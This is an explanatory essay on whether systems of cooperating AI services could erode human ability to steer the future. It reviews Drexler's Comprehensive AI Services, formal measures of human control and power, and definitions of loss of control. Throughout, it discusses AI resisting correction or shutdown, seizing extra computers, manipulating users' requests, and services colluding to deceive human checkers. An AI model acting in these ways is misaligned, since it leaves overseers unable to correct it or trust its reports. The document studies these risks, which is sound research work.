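# Whether systems of cooperating AI services could undermine human ability to steer the future

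## From one AI agent to many AI services

Companies now offer much of their advanced AI as services. A person or another program asks for a translation, a code fix or a restaurant booking, and a system supplies it. These systems also call on one another, so a single request may pass through several of them. Researchers disagree about what a world of such services would mean for human control. Some think it could avoid the field's oldest worry, that one very capable machine with its own aims escapes its makers' control. Others think people could lose their say over the future even if no machine tried to take it from them.

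An *AI service* is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a client, using limited time and resources. An *AI agent* is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions to reach a goal. A company can offer an agent as a service, so the categories overlap. A *coordinator* splits a large task among other AI services and combines their results. An AI system is *aligned* if it tries to do what its user or designer intends.

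### The argument about a single agent

The older worry is about a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) traces it to the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Good suggested in 1966 that machines might become better than people at designing machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion", and Bostrom worked out the argument in 2014. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a highly intelligent system need not have goals that people would endorse. He adds that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals (instrumental convergence). An agent with an open-ended goal is more likely to achieve it if the agent continues to exist, keeps that goal, and gains intelligence, technology and resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked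 that even a machine whose goal was to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Such an agent gains by resisting people who try to correct it or switch it off, and if it is far more capable than they are, it will probably succeed.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler, who wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts that an agent of this kind would be dangerous but disputes that advanced AI has to take that form. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, starts from what people want AI to do, such as design a spacecraft, prove a theorem, or care for a patient. These tasks call for services rather than a machine with open-ended goals. In Drexler's usage, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may itself be a program. Inside a self-driving car, for instance, perception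 and planning software serve the other components.

The safety argument rests mainly on each task being bounded. Instrumental convergence applies to agents whose goals extend indefinitely into the future. A system translating one sentence gains nothing from acquiring a data centre or from continuing to run after it finishes. Planning for either would make it slower and more expensive, so developers who optimise hard for quality and cost will tend to train such planning out. Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to support this argument, reasoning that if any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a superhuman level can be combined with a very small one.

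This argument is good as long as the bound holds. Early critics pointed out that a system with a memory can form plans while it works, where training can't remove them. Drexler himself sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he grants that people may well deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as agents that maximise money.

Drexler's main example of a bounded service with a very high level of ability is language translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and is then finished. Doing this well requires knowledge of almost everything, because translating a chemistry textbook takes some chemistry and translating a novel takes an understanding of human motives. Google's engineers saw a hint of this in 2016, when they trained one network to translate between twelve pairs of languages. Sentences with the same meaning produced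 similar patterns inside the network whatever their language, which suggests that it had learned to represent meaning largely independently of any particular language. The network used this ability only to translate. Drexler concludes that it is possible to limit what a system does without limiting what it knows.

There will always be some task that no existing AI service covers, but developing a new service is also a task that services can perform. Some systems would interpret the client's request and ask for clarification, others would propose designs, build candidates and test them, and others would monitor the finished product and gather complaints for the next version. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, with services as tiles that cover it. A coordinator can send a request to the nearest tile by comparing numerical descriptions of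 the task and of the available services, much as an online shop matches a search to its products. When a request falls into a gap between tiles, a service that builds services trains something to fill it. The first use takes more data and computing power because of this training, and a very unfamiliar task may need a whole research effort. Still, the collection can in principle learn to do anything, although no single service has to. Drexler's model uses "comprehensive" for this breadth, which corresponds to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

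Splitting the work up also lets people monitor the calls a neural network makes to other services, even though the network itself may be too opaque to reveal much about what it is doing. Drexler gives the example of a system that organises food production. Calls to cooking and delivery services would be expected, but a request for help with synthesising neurotoxins could set off an alarm.

If machines can take over human tasks one after another, they can also take over the tasks that make up AI research. Drexler's examples in 2019 were modest, such as programs that searched for better network designs. As such tools improve, better AI speeds up the making of better AI, and the feedback loop Good described begins. This can happen with one system building another, without any system rewriting itself. Each new system is released as a fixed version, which engineers can test beforehand and replace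 later.

Drexler thinks this possibility is easy to miss because people learn and act together. But an expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert, and AI developers routinely separate learning from doing. A maker of self-driving cars can pool the experience of its whole fleet and train the next version centrally, so no car needs to learn on the road. Drexler also expects this approach to be more practical than a self-transforming agent, which would have to contain an entire research organisation within one opaque system.

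Drexler is also optimistic because he claims that a system of services does not add up to one big agent and that humans will keep strategic decisions for themselves. But he does not present the model as safe. Services could help someone build exactly the agent that Bostrom describes, and Drexler thinks someone will unless others actively prevent it. Services could also strengthen people with bad intentions, or please their users while harming them, as addictive games and comfortable filter bubbles already do. He also warns that services might together begin to behave like an agent without anyone planning it, and he leaves the conditions for avoiding this to further study.

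### General models in specialised roles

Drexler's forecast was wrong on one major point, the generality of AI systems. In 2019 he wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. A month later OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model (a neural network that learns by predicting text), and GPT-2's successors turned out to be general. In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report section by section and acknowledged that he had envisaged specialised systems for specialised services, whereas a single technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Some critics had expected something like this in 2019, because in image recognition and language processing a single network trained on a whole task had kept outperforming systems assembled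 from separate parts.

Drexler had argued that general agents would be needlessly complicated to build, but language models showed how one system could hold very broad abilities. He judged that this weakened his argument a good deal without overturning it. He also came to think that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had supposed, and that developers would probably build them despite having less need of them. Language models also raised a problem that was missing from the reasoning about bounded tasks. A model may have no lasting goal of its own and still play a character who has one, so the wrong prompt can turn a harmless text predictor into a source of plans for conquest.

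Drexler thought much else had held up. Language models learn an enormous amount without acting in the world, which fits his separation of learning from doing. They can also predict what people would approve of, and he had proposed using this ability to check other systems' plans. Developers had begun to use models to write training data and judge other models' answers, so AI was helping to build AI without any system modifying itself. Companies were also adapting general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions, and Drexler concluded that general ability makes specialised roles easier to fill. He was judging his own work, and an abstract model of how AI gets organised is easier to defend than a forecast of which machines will exist. But his prediction that the most versatile services would interpret what people want and direct other models has held up well.

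By late 2026, most of the new products run on general models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Businesses often use the technology in a narrower role. Presence, a product OpenAI launched in July, gives companies agents that answer questions, use company systems, take approved actions and escalate cases (OpenAI, 2026). Other products also coordinate agents. *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch*, from the newsletter firesidealpha, describes a mode that runs a team of agents in parallel, though it relies solely on the company's own demonstration. In October, OpenAI published an account of using thousands of agents to find new leads in biological data.

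Personal agents fit the 2019 picture least well. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots act for one person across much of that person's digital life. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things they can access. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at their launch in September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after its user has left the conversation. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers who pay $100 a month to those who pay $20.

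Users talk to a single friendly character, but that agent is already partly a coordinator. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots now route different tasks to different models to save computing power. OpenAI puts the cost of one newer model at about a seventh of GPT-6 Astra's on the harder everyday tasks. The tasks are therefore divided by cost, whereas Drexler had expected the division to follow differences in knowledge and skill.

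The shift to general models also changes what keeps a task bounded. Google's 2016 translator could only translate, but a Dot that books a yoga class could do many other things with the same model and logins. Its instructions, the accounts its user has connected, and the points at which it has to ask limit it to the booking. Keverenge reports that Dots seek approval before sensitive actions, and Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes a wallet feature that completes purchases only with the user's approval. These limits are real, but a user can widen them by connecting one more account. The limit on time has also loosened, since the translator stopped after handling a sentence, while an agent can stay on in the background and carry context from one application to the next. Drexler's reasoning about bounded tasks still applies to such products, but only as far as their permissions and instructions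 keep the tasks bounded.

### Losing control without a power-seeking AI

Much of the early argument over Drexler's report was about whether dangerous agents would appear anyway. A separate question is whether humans could lose the ability to steer the future even if no AI system seeks power, either because its makers have aligned it or because its tasks are too small for power to be useful. Steering here means making long-run outcomes follow what humans want, and correcting course when their wants or knowledge change.

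Humans would then lose their ability to steer the future in many small steps, with no moment of takeover. This possibility has recently reached a wide audience. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from October 2026, discusses the new assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI alongside researchers' warnings of "gradual disempowerment".

People who think cooperating AI services could undermine human ability to steer the future see several ways this could happen. A system of services might keep moving towards an outcome that nobody set as a goal for any part of it. People might make the final decisions but choose only among options that AI has drawn up. Services that each work as intended might cause harm through their interactions. Competition might reward the firms and states that take humans out of decisions. Every service might obey its own user while humans still lack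 control over the system as a whole. Institutions that no longer depend on human work might stop serving people. And people who have delegated control to AI might be unable to take it back.

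## What it means for humans to steer the future

Humans steer the future when outcomes would differ if humans wanted something different (responsiveness), they understand their situation well enough to form relevant preferences (understanding), and they can still change course later (correction). Each condition comes in degrees, so humans could lose only part of their ability to steer.

A hypothetical example shows why the definition of steering should include responsiveness. Two countries each face ten yes-or-no policy questions, and in both, policy matches the majority's wishes on eight. In the first country, the government follows public opinion on those eight, so policy would change if the majority changed its mind. In the second, the government would have chosen the same policies whatever people thought, and the majority happens to agree with eight of them. The laws are the same and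 people are equally well off, but the majority steers only in the first country. Nobody could tell the two apart from a list of policies and a single day's opinion polls. An observer would have to wait for opinion to shift or find out how each government makes its decisions.

Understanding matters because people can get what they vote for without knowing what they are voting for. If voters choose a cheap pesticide and don't know that it poisons groundwater, policy follows their votes, but they have expressed no wish about groundwater. People's wishes also have to be their own, since a system could match outcomes to wishes perfectly by changing the wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help and their opinions shifted towards the ones it suggested.

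Steering the future includes being able to correct earlier decisions, so it has to continue over time. If one generation chose, freely and with good information, to hand all later decisions to a machine that nobody could switch off, it would have steered the future once but left its descendants unable to do so.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a similar account. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals, reliably achieve them, and set new ones later. This excludes outcomes that would happen whatever anyone did, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning a lottery. Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts whose goals fit together. At the scale of humanity they find no central authority and no loop that anyone designed, so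 they treat humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

### Authority, approval and oversight

People can keep formal authority over every decision and still fail to steer. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people read as mocking the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had reportedly written the slogan. As Chin and colleagues recount, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The company had full authority over its advertising, but the promotion led to a boycott and the dismissal of its chief executive.

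Steering also doesn't require a human to approve each step. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) sets out the terms used in the debate over autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human "in the loop" uses force only on a human command, while one with a human "on the loop" acts by itself but a human can override it. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control", which might suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. A commander who sets the aims and limits, follows events and can call off an attack may well have more influence over the outcome than an operator who approves hundreds of targets in a hurry.

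Steering the future is also different from controlling a particular AI system. Chin and colleagues point out that humans can lose control of things they care about without any AI gaining it. Courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence are worse at establishing the truth, and journals swamped with fake papers are worse at finding good research, although no AI controls either institution. Humans might also have no direct control over some AI system and still reliably get the food supply, health care and politics they want.

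### Measuring control and power

Several researchers have put parts of this idea into mathematics. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalise responsiveness for a single AI system by asking what would happen if the person changed their mind. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot acts, the user may ask it to shut down, and the chatbot acts again. Let $H=0$ stand for a request to shut down, $S=0$ for an actual shutdown, and $U$ for the value of the result to the user. The chatbot is *obedient* if

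$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1,$$

where "do" means that the analyst imposes the request, whatever led up to it. The user is *vigilant* if they ask for shutdown whenever they can expect stopping to be better for them than carrying on. And the chatbot is *non-obstructive* if it leaves the user at least as well off as shutdown would, $\mathbb{E}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]$, across a whole range of changes in what the user values and how the user then behaves. Carey and Everitt prove that, for all changes that leave the user's vigilance intact, a system is non-obstructive exactly when it obeys and keeps the user vigilant.

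A system can do what its user wants and still fail this test. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The two distortions cancel, so it shuts down exactly when the user would really want it to. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask, and its expected value to them is −1, compared with 0 for shutdown. Like the government of the second country, the chatbot suits people only as long as they go on wanting the same things.

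Another flaw in the test is that a system can pass it by making itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be a disaster, since almost any other outcome would then be better. Carey and Everitt therefore also require *caution*, meaning that a shutdown must never leave the user with negative expected value, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$. Their model has only one AI system and one instruction, so it can't be used to determine whether people control a large collection of services.

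Another family of measures quantifies how much a person can bring about. The oldest, called "empowerment", is the largest amount of information that a person's actions $a$ can carry about the resulting state of the world $s'$, or $\max I(a;s')$. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains why it matters that the actions are the person's own. A helpful machine can leave every outcome available in principle while the person's own actions no longer bring them about, and a measure based only on which outcomes remain possible would not detect the change.

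Information is not quite the same as getting what one wants, however, since an action can have large and predictable effects that are useless to the person. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead. If $V(g)$ is the probability that a person would achieve goal $g$ if they had it, their power is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta},$$

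summed over all the goals the person might have. The exponent $\zeta$, which they set at 2, gives extra weight to reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results, has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits.

The formula gives the majority different amounts of power in the two countries. Suppose that each combination of answers to the ten questions is a possible goal, and that in both countries the majority cannot affect the two questions on which policy goes against it. In the first country, the majority could obtain any of $2^8 = 256$ combinations, so its power is 8 bits. In the second, it would get the same combination whatever it wanted, so its power is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

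Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a refined version of the measure from a list of axioms. It discounts goals that take a long time to reach. A further formula combines power over all later moments and penalises periods when people have little of it, which captures part of correction. The measure also reflects people's limited knowledge and imperfect reasoning by modelling how they actually behave when they have a given goal. It does not register changes in the goals themselves, so someone whom a machine has persuaded to want only one thing still scores highly if they could have achieved many others. Heitzig and Potham accept this because they want an AI system to protect people's power without having to guess what people currently want.

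Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, takes a more suspicious approach. Oberman considers an AI system that can only give advice, and lets $\varepsilon$ stand for the share of a person's behaviour that follows it. In a situation $x$, the person's power is what they can guarantee even if the advice is as bad as possible:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon).$$

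Here $\pi$ is the person's own plan, $\sigma$ is the adviser's choice of messages, and $V_u$ is the value of the result by the standard $u$. Reliance changes over time as $\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\varepsilon_t + \eta(1-\varepsilon_t)$, so it fades at rate $\delta$ and grows at a rate $\eta$ that depends on the message. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can't find the way alone, even though the driver's goals never changed.

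As long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, more reliance never raises what the person can guarantee, whatever they value, and usually lowers it. An adviser rewarded for approval may also have a reason to build up reliance. In one of Oberman's worked examples, the adviser's best strategy builds up reliance when a session lasts sixteen rounds but not when it lasts fifteen. The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that people either follow the advice or ignore it, and leaves out those who use it to inform their own plans, so it probably overstates the loss for careful users.

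### How others define loss of control

Most definitions of "loss of control" are narrower than a loss of steering because they cover only cases where an AI system escapes its operators' control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. These scenarios require AI systems that can undermine control, tend to do so, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. A footnote calls these scenarios "active" and distinguishes them from "passive" ones, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control erodes, even if no AI system acts to undermine it. The chapter covers only active scenarios.

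*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws the same distinction. It attributes passive loss of control to competitive pressure and trust in AI systems, which lead people to delegate decisions that then become too complex or opaque to oversee. It accepts that people could lose control without any AI seeking power, but reviews evidence only on AI that does. Much of the published evidence on "loss of control" therefore has little bearing on whether a society of obedient services could stop responding to human wishes.

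Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared official and scholarly definitions of "loss of control" and found no agreement. The research institute RAND defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists AI systems that go against their instructions, exceed their intended scope, pursue unintended goals or resist shutdown. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open whether humans could recover control, while other definitions require that they have no clear way to do so.

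Not all of these definitions require an AI with goals of its own. A malfunction might be enough for several, and Stix and colleagues expect that malfunctions could cause a loss of control even if alignment were solved. But the definitions still require some AI system to go wrong. If every service did what its client asked, it is hard to see how any of them would apply, even if nobody could influence where the services were taking society as a whole. Stix and colleagues rank events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop, with permanent disasters such as human extinction in the top category. They leave human disempowerment out of this classification because they consider it too uncertain.

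Other authors also consider a slower loss of control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate catastrophic risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that humans could also lose control as AI systems slowly gain more economic, cultural and governmental influence.

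Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently reduces its potential. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, which weaken society's resilience until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

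Accumulative risk covers cases with no rebellious AI, but it differs from a loss of steering. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis ends in collapse, whereas people could lose their ability to steer in a rich and stable society. The second country would be an example if its government were a network of AI services. A society could also go through repeated AI-related disasters and keep its ability to steer, as long as people understood what was happening and could still change course.

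### A minister, a passenger and a few rulers

A ruler might have a minister who runs the country flawlessly and does exactly what the ruler wants. If the minister would carry out different wishes just as faithfully, the country responds to the ruler. It is harder to establish whether the ruler understands enough about the country, since almost everything the ruler knows about it comes from the minister. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) gives a formal condition under which an algorithm fully controls a judge who makes the final decision. The condition is that, in a given case, some output would lead the judge to the decision the algorithm is aiming for. If the ruler accepts every proposal the minister makes, the minister would meet this condition, even if he never took advantage of it.

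This ruler's power depends on how it is measured. Heitzig and Potham count the goals people can reach given how the AI actually behaves, so an obedient minister makes the ruler very powerful. Oberman counts only what the ruler can secure however badly the minister advises, and a ruler who follows all advice can secure very little. Oberman takes this from the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which people are not free as long as they depend on someone else's goodwill, even if that person never mistreats them. Both measures are useful here, the first for describing how much the ruler steers today and the second for how secure that control is. Security matters more for long-run outcomes, because the minister's goodwill would have to last as long as the future the ruler hopes to shape.

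A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't approve the turns and may not know the way, but still decides where to go. The passenger steers as long as they can name any destination, notice when the car is heading somewhere else, and change their mind during the trip. Chin and colleagues reach the same conclusion by ranking goals, since people can lose control of a lower-level goal without losing control of a higher one. Oberman's driver, who can no longer find the way alone, has lost a skill and some security but still chooses the destination. The comparison is less reassuring for a whole society because, unlike a passenger who usually knows the destination before getting in, a society often finds out what it wants by working through the details it would be handing over to AI services.

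The last case is a world in which a handful of people command all the AI services and everyone else commands none. Outcomes respond to human wishes, so in a narrow sense humans steer. As Chin and colleagues argue, it makes little sense to speak of control without adding whose control it is. Heitzig and Potham build a view about this into their formula for the power of a whole population,

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

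where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ in bits and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With $\xi = 1$, two people with one bit each give $P = 0$. If one of them has two bits and the other none, $P$ falls to about −0.32. Giving the stronger one twenty bits, or a thousand, brings $P$ back towards 0 but never above it, and adding an all-powerful third person changes nothing.

Heitzig and Potham chose their axioms to produce this result, so the formula can't prove that concentrated power is bad, but it does show how to state that judgement exactly. For humanity to steer, a large share of people must have some influence, and a world with a few all-powerful rulers falls well short of that. It is still a different problem from a world where nobody steers, because a ruler could decide to share power.

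### Whether anyone steers now

Some people think that humanity has no ability to steer the future in the first place. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, holds that nobody has ever been in charge of history's long-run direction, which came out of competition and technical change that no one planned as a whole. Chin and colleagues mention a similar argument by Lee, that humans cannot lose control they never had. They also discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a political or social system but never command it. Watson and Brezovec recommend working with a system's own logic, by watching how it behaves and changing the conditions it operates under. Chin and colleagues reply that the disagreement is mostly about wording, because someone who can reliably get results in that way has control in every sense that matters here.

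There are also clear successes. Scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production and later tightened the limits, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. This example, which Chin and colleagues also use, meets all three conditions. People understood the problem, the outcome changed because they wanted it to, and they adjusted the policy as they learned more. It was easier than most cases because relatively few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were available. Governments also agreed to limit greenhouse gases in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but global emissions kept rising.

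Humanity has a limited ability to steer its future, on some questions and often late. Hanson's point is a good reason to measure any loss against that modest record instead of an imagined past in which humanity chose its path. But even this limited ability could decline, and people exercise much of it on a smaller scale than world history, such as when voters replace governments or courts stop a harmful practice. The lack of overall steering may also have mattered less in the past because economies and states needed people's work and cooperation.

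Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual decline, including Kasirzadeh's, underestimate how much people steer. In these accounts, each harm reinforces the next, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to notice, form movements and fight over AI, which could slow the process, reverse it or change its direction. Organised resistance that changes the course of a technology is a form of steering, so this prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody steers. But resistance works only if people understand what they are resisting and still have some means of changing it, so the outcome remains uncertain.

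### Whether control matters if outcomes are good

Even someone who accepts all this could ask why losing control matters if AI systems produce better results. Human steering has led to wars as well as successes like the Montreal Protocol. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, denies that control is always good. Self-control is usually good, but control over others can amount to slavery, so some kinds of control over AI might also be wrong. A proof by Carey and Everitt partly supports the objection. They show that an AI system benefits its user if it always shuts down when it should and never makes shutdown harmful. The proof doesn't require the system to obey.

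That proof, however, assumes that the system already understands the user's interests correctly. When a system is wrong about them, a user who can give it instructions has a way to limit the damage. As AI systems get better at predicting what people want, users will need to correct them less often, but people also change their values as they learn. For example, a system that perfectly served the values of 1800 and that nobody could redirect would still defend slavery today.

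Control may also be worth having for its own sake. Heitzig and Potham note that philosophers from several rival schools of ethics have defended a duty to empower people, especially those with little power. Many people would rather make some of their own mistakes than have a wiser manager run their lives, and that preference seems relevant to whether an outcome is good.

Nyholm's worry about slavery applies to control over AI systems, and steering requires only some of that control. Steering also allows delegation. A society that cares mainly about results can hand decisions to AI wherever AI does better, compare the results with what it wanted, and take the decisions back if the results fall short. The objection conflicts with steering only when someone uses it to argue for a handover that people could not reverse. That person would have to be confident that the AI's judgement is better now,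 and that people who don't yet exist, with knowledge nobody yet has, would agree.

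## Whether a system of services can have a goal that no service has

A collection of AI services could be dangerous in the way Bostrom described if the whole collection pursued a goal, even though each service did only a small job. People would then face something like a single powerful agent that nobody had set out to build. Drexler considers the case for expecting this very weak. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

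1. A service with a bounded task has no reason to seek power.
2. A group of rational agents need not maximise any one thing.
3. Services that compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals can't easily deceive people together.
4. A system of such services is therefore not a power-seeking agent.

The premises describe what people could build, which may differ from what they will build. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agrees that, well before any single superhuman AI exists, services will probably be able to do most difficult mental work. But he expects a system of services to behave much more like an agent with an open-ended goal than Drexler allows.

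### Bounded tasks

Drexler argues that a service with a bounded task will often lack both the reason and the ability to seek power, since strong optimisation narrows what a system can do. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because engineers who optimise hard for one purpose leave out whatever serves another. Better translation services should likewise have less spare capacity for scheming, as long as developers limit the task in space, time and scope and penalise side effects and the use of computing power.

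In an early discussion of the report, Ngo asked what a service would do if it noticed that it could do its bounded task better by seizing more computers. A service that would seize them seems unsafe, while one that wouldn't isn't fully rational by the standard of its own goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised the report, replied that the service would seize them, and that safety depends on a deadline too short for the extra computers to help. A translation service with two seconds to finish has no use for a second data centre, but an agent with a year to raise a company's sales might benefit from one. The premise is therefore sound for short tasks and gets weaker as tasks get longer. The racing car is also a poor comparison for current products, since the same general model can both translate and sell.

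### Rational parts without a common goal

Economists often define rationality with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some function that assigns a number to each outcome. Drexler points out that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no chance to contradict itself.

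A group's preferences can be inconsistent even if every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. From best to worst, the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no single ranking fits the group's choices. Drexler also notes that a client can choose between rival services. Treating those services as a single agent assumes that the client has no such choice.

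All this shows that a group *need not* have a goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a criterion for when it does. A group counts as an agent if modelling it as a single rational decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts what it will do, including after someone changes its circumstances. The criterion excludes trivial cases, such as a goal of indifference to everything, which would fit any behaviour.

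Their main example is a common design in machine learning that pairs an "actor" with a "critic". The critic predicts how much reward $R$ each action $a$ will bring, and its only goal is accuracy. It does best by minimising the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}[(R-q(a))^2]$, which makes its prediction $q(a)$ equal to the average reward for that action, $\mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$. The actor's only goal is a high score from the critic. Put together, the pair chooses

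$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a q(a) = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a].$$

Two services can together maximise a reward that neither maximises alone. For example, a news site could use one service to predict how many clicks each headline will get and another to publish the headline with the highest prediction. If misleading headlines get the most clicks, the pair will publish misleading headlines. An inspector who checked the services separately would find that the first makes accurate predictions and the second receives no data on actual clicks.

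This example is a problem for Drexler, because his main safeguard relies on some services proposing and others judging. It shows that a system can have an unbounded goal even when the goal of every part is bounded. People still had a part in setting that goal, since engineers choose the reward in an actor-critic system and the news site chose to publish by predicted clicks.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that supports Drexler's argument that fixed functions can't conspire, because they can't negotiate or adjust their behaviour to suit one another. They show that the parts of a group don't form a non-trivial agent if each part follows a fixed policy, whatever happens to the policies and mechanisms around it, and if the simplified description of the group loses no information about what the parts observe. In the news example, the forecaster would have to keep its old predictions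 even after readers' tastes changed. AI companies usually retrain their services when results get worse, which brings back the adjustment that the theorem assumes is absent. Language models also fit the fixed-policy assumption poorly, because a model with fixed weights can behave very differently after reading about a new situation.

Even parts with identical goals can fail to act as a single agent. Suppose two services share a payoff of 2 if both pick option X, 1 if both pick option Y, and 0 if they differ. Both picking Y is stable, because either would lose by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick X. But if each service assumes that the other will match its choice, both pick X and the pair behaves like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues use a similar case to show that whether the parts act as one agent depends on how they reason about each other. They suggest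 that this matters especially for AI, where an agent may be dealing with copies of itself.

Whether a population looks like a single agent can also depend on the rule for combining its members' decisions. In one simulation, citizens of five countries, 1,000 people in total, voted on how much their own country would pollute. A model that treated each country as one agent then predicted the pollution levels after the citizens' preferences changed. When countries followed the median voter, the model's error was 88.6% smaller than that of a forecast that pollution would stay the same. It was 95.0% smaller under a scheme that pays citizens to report their preferences honestly, for which the one-agent description is exact in theory. When a random citizen decided for each country, the model did 9.3% worse than the simple forecast.

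### Rivals and critics

Drexler's premise about deception addresses the common worry that very capable AI systems asked to check one another would cooperate against the people relying on them. He argues that joint deception is harder to sustain when the many participants have different histories, goals and information, when they make one-off decisions that the others can't observe, and when a single defector is enough to expose it. Developers have ordinary reasons to create these circumstances, because several independent proposals and a range of critics produce better answers.

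In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent restatement of his views, Drexler calls the general pattern an "agency architecture" and compares it to how institutions run large projects. Rival AI systems draw up plans, and humans choose between the plans while other systems point out problems. Specialised services then carry out the chosen plan with fixed authority and budgets, and monitors report what goes wrong so that people can revise it. People would rely on the structure as a whole, so they wouldn't have to trust any single component.

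Services may be too similar to keep each other in check. Drexler lists similarity between participants among the things that make collusion easier, and many current services run on the same few general models. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) count this similarity as an advantage for groups of agents, since copies of one model are less likely to work at cross purposes. But it also makes them less independent when they check each other's work. They could share a blind spot and all approve the same bad plan without any deception. Developers can respond by using different models, training them differently and limiting what they tell each other, though this is less convenient.

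Even excellent critics would address only part of the problem, because the two services at the news site deceive nobody and don't need to conspire. A critic that judged headlines one at a time might approve nearly all of them and fail to detect how the site was changing overall.

### Whether developers will keep the parts separate

Ngo's central objection is that more powerful individual services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

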